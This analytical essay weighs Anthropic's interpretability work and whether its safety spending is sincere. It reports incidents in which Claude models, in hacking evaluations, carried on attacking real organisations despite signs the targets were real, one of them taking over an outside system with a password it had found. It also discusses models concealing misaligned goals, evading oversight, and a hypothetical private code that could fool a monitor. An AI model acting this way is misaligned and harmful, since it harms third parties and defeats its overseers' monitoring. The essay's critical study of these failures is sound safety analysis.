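In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company and a testing partner misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access and that everything was a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes this as pre-deployment testing, the same stage at which white-box audits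 take place.

The three models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What its written reasoning concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real (in all four runs) | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The target might be real, but was probably simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model | The target was real | Stopped |

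In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, but noted that only the newest model had stopped by itself.

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them. SecurityWeek reports a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The first review had missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR's investigation.

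No interpretability tool could have detected that someone had left a network connection open, and none was needed to see the models' reasoning, which was written out in the transcripts. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's account says that checking the connections and monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have helped, and it doesn't mention interpretability. If someone at the company had read the transcripts in April, Anthropic could have stopped the later break-ins without using interpretability.

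A fairer question is whether an audit could have predicted that Opus 4.7 would carry on once it knew its target was real. The researchers already had a suitable method. They could have put the model in a properly sealed copy of the test, suppressed the direction for test awareness, and seen whether it still attacked systems it took to be real. They could also have tried a more convincing simulation without using interpretability, but a model that suspected a trick might have behaved better than it would in reality. Interpretability could therefore reasonably have revealed the tendency, if someone had thought to look for it.

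The incidents also show that auditors can't assume test awareness always makes a model look safer than it is, which is the usual worry about it. Opus 4 did behave better in the blackmail experiment when it stated that it was in a test. But in the hacking exercises, the models attacked real organisations largely because they mistook them for part of a test. When an exercise tells a model to break into things, wrongly believing that nothing is real removes its reason to hold back.

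How much the incidents count against Anthropic's audits depends on whether the models were at fault. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in his list of complaints about the company, which Mowshowitz quoted. Anthropic later walked the letter back. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* discussed two problems with the models' alignment in more depth, alongside the company's security improvements. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic was most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5. If recklessness contributed to the incidents, the audits of Mythos 5 before its release either missed it or did not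 lead Anthropic to act on it.

Such faults are hard to find because they are rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that reached real systems. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. White-box audits have the same problem, because a probe or an SAE shows a model's activity only on the inputs the auditor chooses.

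### What Anthropic told investors

The share sale gave Anthropic a legal reason to describe the limits of its safety checks. Wang and Soni report that in the September draft of the prospectus, Anthropic warned that models might recognise tests and that some abilities emerging during training may stay hidden until they cause a serious incident after release. In the public version, according to The New Republic, the company also warned that it might have to withdraw or retrain a released model as a result.

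Anthropic went further in its public filing, where it called its monitoring incomplete and said it might miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The company said that more capable models had become better at getting round oversight, including by concealing misaligned goals. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that it also acknowledged new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place.

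These warnings don't show how often Anthropic's audits fail, but the break-ins are more concrete evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the four models worked for between 10 and 34 hours per session, and that one of them, when it couldn't complete a task, used a password it had found to take control of an outside system. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the models were trying to escape human oversight. Since these models apparently weren't scheming, the cases are a poor test of whether interpretability can find a model that is. But they do show that the assessment process as a whole failed to find dangerous behaviour before it did harm.

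IBTimes UK reports that AI models assigned to assess other models had themselves misbehaved. This matters for interpretability because Anthropic relies on AI models to run automated audits, and Claude writes the descriptions in natural language autoencoders. If Claude learned to describe its own activity in a flattering way, the descriptions would become less trustworthy when the company most needed them. Training gives some protection, because a false description should make the reconstruction of that activity less accurate. But the two copies of Claude, one writing descriptions and the other reconstructing activity from them, could settle on a private code in which a harmless phrase stood for a harmful thought. Checks with simpler tools, such as probes, would make such a code easier to detect.

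### How far Anthropic is from its 2027 goal

Amodei's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. By late 2026 Anthropic regularly used interpretability in its audits, which it had not done when he set the goal. It had used interpretability to detect suspicions that models never expressed, and to trace at least one fault to the data that caused it. Interpretability probes could also help block dangerous requests.

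This is progress, but auditors still can't reliably detect most problems. In the best public measurement, the automated auditor found the planted goal at most 15% of the time without the training data. Human teams did much better in 2025, but they had that data and knew there was something to find. An auditor examining a new Claude model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and can't tell when to stop looking.

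Anthropic's own language suggests that its interpretability tools are still limited. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's discussion of the company's August 2026 report, examines a definition that counts a computation as misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. Under the definition, this understanding might come from "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The definition also covers scheming that leaves the output looking harmless, a kind of problem that only internal access could reveal.

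The goal also lacks an agreed measure. The Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests that standard benchmarks for interpretability might be premature, but that without some such ranking a government can't tell which companies do enough of it. Faults planted in models could provide a measure if outsiders chose them and kept them secret. Catching five out of five would be fairly good evidence that an audit detects more than half of such faults, since an audit that detects half would catch all five only about 3% of the time. To support a claim of 95% detection with similar confidence, an audit would have to catch 59 out of 59. Anthropic could run such a trial before the end of 2027, leaving some models without planted faults to test for false alarms as well.

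## What Anthropic pays for the research and gives up for safety

Amodei answers Froman's cynic by saying that Anthropic paid for interpretability for years before it had any commercial value. This is convincing only if a company concerned solely with its reputation would not have done the same.

### When a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity

Suppose, with invented figures, that an interpretability programme costs a company 20 and earns it a reputation worth 100 in recruits, investment and goodwill. A company that cares nothing for safety still comes out 80 ahead. A sincere company, which also values the programme's safety benefit at 30, comes out 110 ahead. Both will fund the research, so the fact that a company funds it says almost nothing about its motives. Holding back a powerful model might be different:

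| Action | Cost | Value of reputation earned | Insincere company's net gain | Sincere company's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the research | 20 | 100 | 80 | 110 |
| Hold back a model | 120 | 100 | −20 | 10 |

Delaying a model's release is a costly signal of sincerity about safety when the delay costs more than it returns in reputation and sales, but no more than those returns plus the value a sincere company places on the added safety. Only a sincere company would accept such a delay. If the delay cost more than that, even a sincere company would refuse it, so refusing a very large sacrifice doesn't prove insincerity.

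The size of a research programme can help show whether a company sincerely cares about safety, even when the programme's existence doesn't. Suppose doubling the budget from 20 to 40 raised the value of the company's reputation only from 100 to 105. A company that cared only about its reputation would stop at 20. One that also cared about safety would spend the extra 20 if it expected more than 15 worth of additional safety. The most informative part of Anthropic's interpretability budget is therefore whatever it spends beyond the amount needed to impress outsiders.

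Outsiders can judge only the sacrifices they hear about, and that publicity improves the company's reputation, which offsets some of the loss. In autumn 2026 Amodei answered Nathan Calvin's criticisms with a list of commercially costly things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year. He accepted that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz, who published the reply, saw no "nefarious schemes" in these actions, but thought other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

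### Safety's share of the computing

In September 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a first measure of how much it puts into safety research. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, 12% of the computing power went to safety.

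Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, the safety computing cost about $356 million over those six months. The true figure could be quite different, because the total includes staff use of Claude and the sample week came after the half-year ended.

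Anthropic may have given up more in sales than it spent on computing for safety. It told investors that its customers wanted more computing power than it had. By the same estimates, it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and received $16.29 billion in revenue, or almost $7 for each dollar spent. At that rate, the computing used for safety could have supported about $2.4 billion of sales. The lost sales may have been far smaller, because Anthropic might have used the computing to train models instead, and the extra customers might have paid less than the average. Still, Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

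A critic can say that Anthropic warns of existential risk while giving other research almost 16 times as much computing as safety. Anthropic replies that its figures are conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability research. If such work took up a hypothetical 10% of the computing, crediting half of it to safety would raise safety's share from 6% to 11%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing. This is partly true of interpretability. Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of computing, but working out what its features mean also takes researchers' time.

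One week's measurement can't show what share of computing safety research normally gets. Suppose safety researchers use 6 units every week, while other research uses 94 during a large training run and 44 between runs. Safety's share is then 6% during the run and 12% between runs, with no change in the computing safety researchers use. Anthropic says it will publish the measurements regularly, which would help with this problem but wouldn't settle what counts as safety. For example, a filter that Anthropic needs before it can sell a model might count, though a company indifferent to safety would pay for that too.

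Outsiders also can't check how Anthropic sorted its work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to verify that AI companies have moved computing away from making models more capable. Companies would log all their computing in a database, with details such as who ran each job and on which chips, and then disclose the totals. Dean and Larsen think that companies could cheat the basic version, and that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean percentage points, the error could be as large as the entire share that Anthropic reported for safety.

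*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these. Anthropic also expects the figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down together. This suggests that how Anthropic now divides its computing power depends on competition as well as its own view of the danger.

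None of these figures is specific to interpretability. The Indian Express notes that the draft prospectus contained no figure for safety research, and in the public version Anthropic called its computing "a single, shared resource across all workloads" without explaining how it divides that resource. The evidence therefore still lacks the interpretability team's size and budget, which matter more to the argument than the 6%.

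Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and $35 billion in revenue over the year to September 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who cites the prospectus. A hypothetical team of 100 costing $2 million a person, including computing, would use less than 0.6% of that revenue. A company could easily justify this by the recruits and publicity it brought in. In 2021, when Anthropic had raised $124 million and had nothing to sell, even a team costing $5 million a year would have used 4% of that money annually. The early spending is therefore better evidence of sincerity, though it also came when investors had little else to judge the company by.

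### Publishing methods that rivals can use

Anthropic has published most of its main interpretability methods, and in 2025 it released tools that let outsiders trace circuits in models whose weights are public. Its reason, as Amodei told Froman, is that understanding AI models is a public good. A company that wanted only a private advantage would have kept the methods to itself.

But a company that wanted a reputation would also have published its interpretability research. Publishing lets people see and admire the work, and it helps with hiring because scientists often prefer employers who let them publish. Outside researchers who use Anthropic's tools may also improve them at no cost to Anthropic, and may become good candidates for its jobs. Rivals can't use the published methods to examine Claude without its weights, which Anthropic keeps private. Anthropic therefore gives up little by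 publishing a method that has no commercial use.

Anthropic gives up more when it publishes a method that saves money. A competitor that learned from *Constitutional Classifiers++* how to use probes in its safeguards could screen its own traffic more cheaply and lower its prices. The paper is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is sincere about safety than *Scaling Monosemanticity* is, though it attracted less attention. How much better depends on what competitors already knew, and Google DeepMind was also using probes.

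Anthropic has also published results that embarrass it, and these bear on the charge of safety-washing. It reported in 2024 that written instructions did about as well as steering, and in 2025 that part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. The second result made the company's safety evidence less convincing just as the company was releasing the model. Anthropic probably does gain from looking candid, as a cynic might reply, but its interpretability team could have skipped the experiment and few outsiders would have noticed.

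These are among the few possible sacrifices that concern interpretability itself. If the research starts to bring in customers and Anthropic takes longer and longer to publish methods it already uses in Claude, that would suggest the company is putting commercial advantage first, unless the delay has a security reason.

### Models held back and training paused

Amodei lists larger sacrifices. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Amodei thinks Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead over competitors by waiting, and says many companies used the time to secure their systems.

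This looks like the second row of the table, but the cost is hard to judge. A company without enough computing power to meet demand can keep its chips busy with older models, so it loses less by delaying a new one than a company with idle chips would. It still loses the higher prices a better model might command, and customers may leave for a rival. But keeping a model from the public because it is too good at hacking is also impressive advertising for it, and Anthropic would have risked lawsuits and new laws if criminals had used Mythos for a serious attack.

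Anthropic gets less in return for its strict filters on biology questions. They sometimes block harmless questions, and Amodei says that biologists joke about them and competitors cite them when selling against Claude. He calls this painful, because Anthropic wants biomedical researchers as customers, and says the company spent months trying to reduce the errors. Few customers are likely to admire a filter that interrupts their work. The filters do help the company avoid blame for a biological attack, but a firm that cared only about its reputation might have accepted that small risk and used looser filters, as Amodei implies some competitors have.

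Anthropic also paused some training in 2026. In its August post on alignment and security, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports, citing the public prospectus, that the company also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

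Anthropic presents these decisions as precautions, and pausing does hurt a company when rivals are close behind. But the August pause followed the break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed in July. By then another incident would have been much more damaging, especially with a share sale approaching, so even an insincere management would have had good reason to stop. A pause before anything had gone wrong would have been stronger evidence of sincerity.

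Amodei's other examples include supporting California's SB 53 (an AI safety law), arguing that the government should have the power to block model releases, favouring limits on chip exports, refusing to sell to companies controlled from China, and the dispute with the Department of War. Some of these were probably very expensive. They make it more believable that Anthropic's leaders care about what AI does to the world, which is a reason to be somewhat less suspicious of everything the company does, including its interpretability research. But a sincere company can still run a research programme mainly for recruitment, and risking its future in a dispute with the government doesn't show that Anthropic chose SAEs for the right reasons.

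The same is true of the restrictions on Mythos and on biology questions, since Anthropic didn't need an interpretability team to see the danger in either case. Probes may help make such filters cheaper and more accurate, but then interpretability reduces what Anthropic gives up for safety.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the dangers of more capable models. The new version, 3.0, dropped the pledge in earlier versions to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

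Under the new policy, Anthropic will maintain a roadmap of safety work, which it can change, and publish a report every three to six months on the risks its models pose. Senior executives, the board and the company's trust get a chance to stop large advances in capability. The policy also separates what Anthropic intends to do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. His defense draws on his theory of the race to the top, which he says works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. If Anthropic paused alone and less careful companies carried on, it might lose its influence over them without delaying dangerous AI by much, so a company sincere about safety could decide not to pause alone.

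Critics think Anthropic withdrew a promise as it became expensive to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. He calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can revise it at any time, so in his view it works only if people trust the company. He also cites Peter Wildeford, who thinks Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance will largely have failed if the company doesn't follow the rules it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead.

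A pledge is an unusual costly signal because the company benefits before it has to give anything up. Anthropic's reputation gained as soon as it published the pledge, but the company would have given something up only if it had ever had to stop. An insincere company would make such a pledge and drop it when it might soon have to stop. Dropping the pledge doesn't prove insincerity, since a sincere company may change its mind about pausing alone, but it does mean that outsiders should give Anthropic much less credit for promises about the future than for what it has already given up.

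The change also affects interpretability more directly than most of the company's other decisions, because it gives researchers less power over what happens after an audit, even if the audit is as good as before. Suppose a white-box audit found signs that a new model was hiding its aims, and nobody could find an innocent explanation. Under a firm pledge to stop without adequate safeguards, the researchers could have argued that the company was obliged to pause. Under version 3.0, they can report the finding and try to persuade the executives.

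Calvin listed the new policy among his reasons for doubting the company, along with $500 billion of computing deals, the heavy use of computing to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. He also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said placed no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended both the framework and the new policy on grounds of flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. These complaints concern the company's wider conduct and are not evidence that its interpretability research is poor or chosen for show.

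### What a late release would cost

In the draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and its customers' use of Claude, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Calvin quoted a similar view from the company, that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic again argues that it can influence the industry only from the frontier. Critics reply that this argument can justify releasing almost any model on time.

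Anthropic could pay for a great deal of interpretability research and still find it very expensive to act on a single result if that meant delaying a model. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or more than $5.5 billion a month. If releasing a model a month late reduced that month's sales by 10%, which is an invented figure, the delay would cost about $550 million, more than the rough estimate above for six months of safety computing.

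The best evidence that the programme is sincere would be a model delayed because of an interpretability finding, especially if the model had passed its ordinary tests and Anthropic could have released it without outsiders knowing of a problem. Nobody has publicly reported such a case. There may have been no finding serious enough, or Anthropic may have delayed a model without explaining why. The independent evaluators Anthropic plans to admit could look for such delays, and for findings the company overruled, if they had access to the audit results and the discussions before each release.

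Shareholders couldn't easily prevent such a delay. Anthropic created a special share for its founders, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and the trust can choose a majority of the board. The company warned investors that the founders' control could lead to decisions against investors' financial interests. Competition would still make a delay expensive, but the founders have kept enough power to delay anyway if the interpretability team gives them a reason to.
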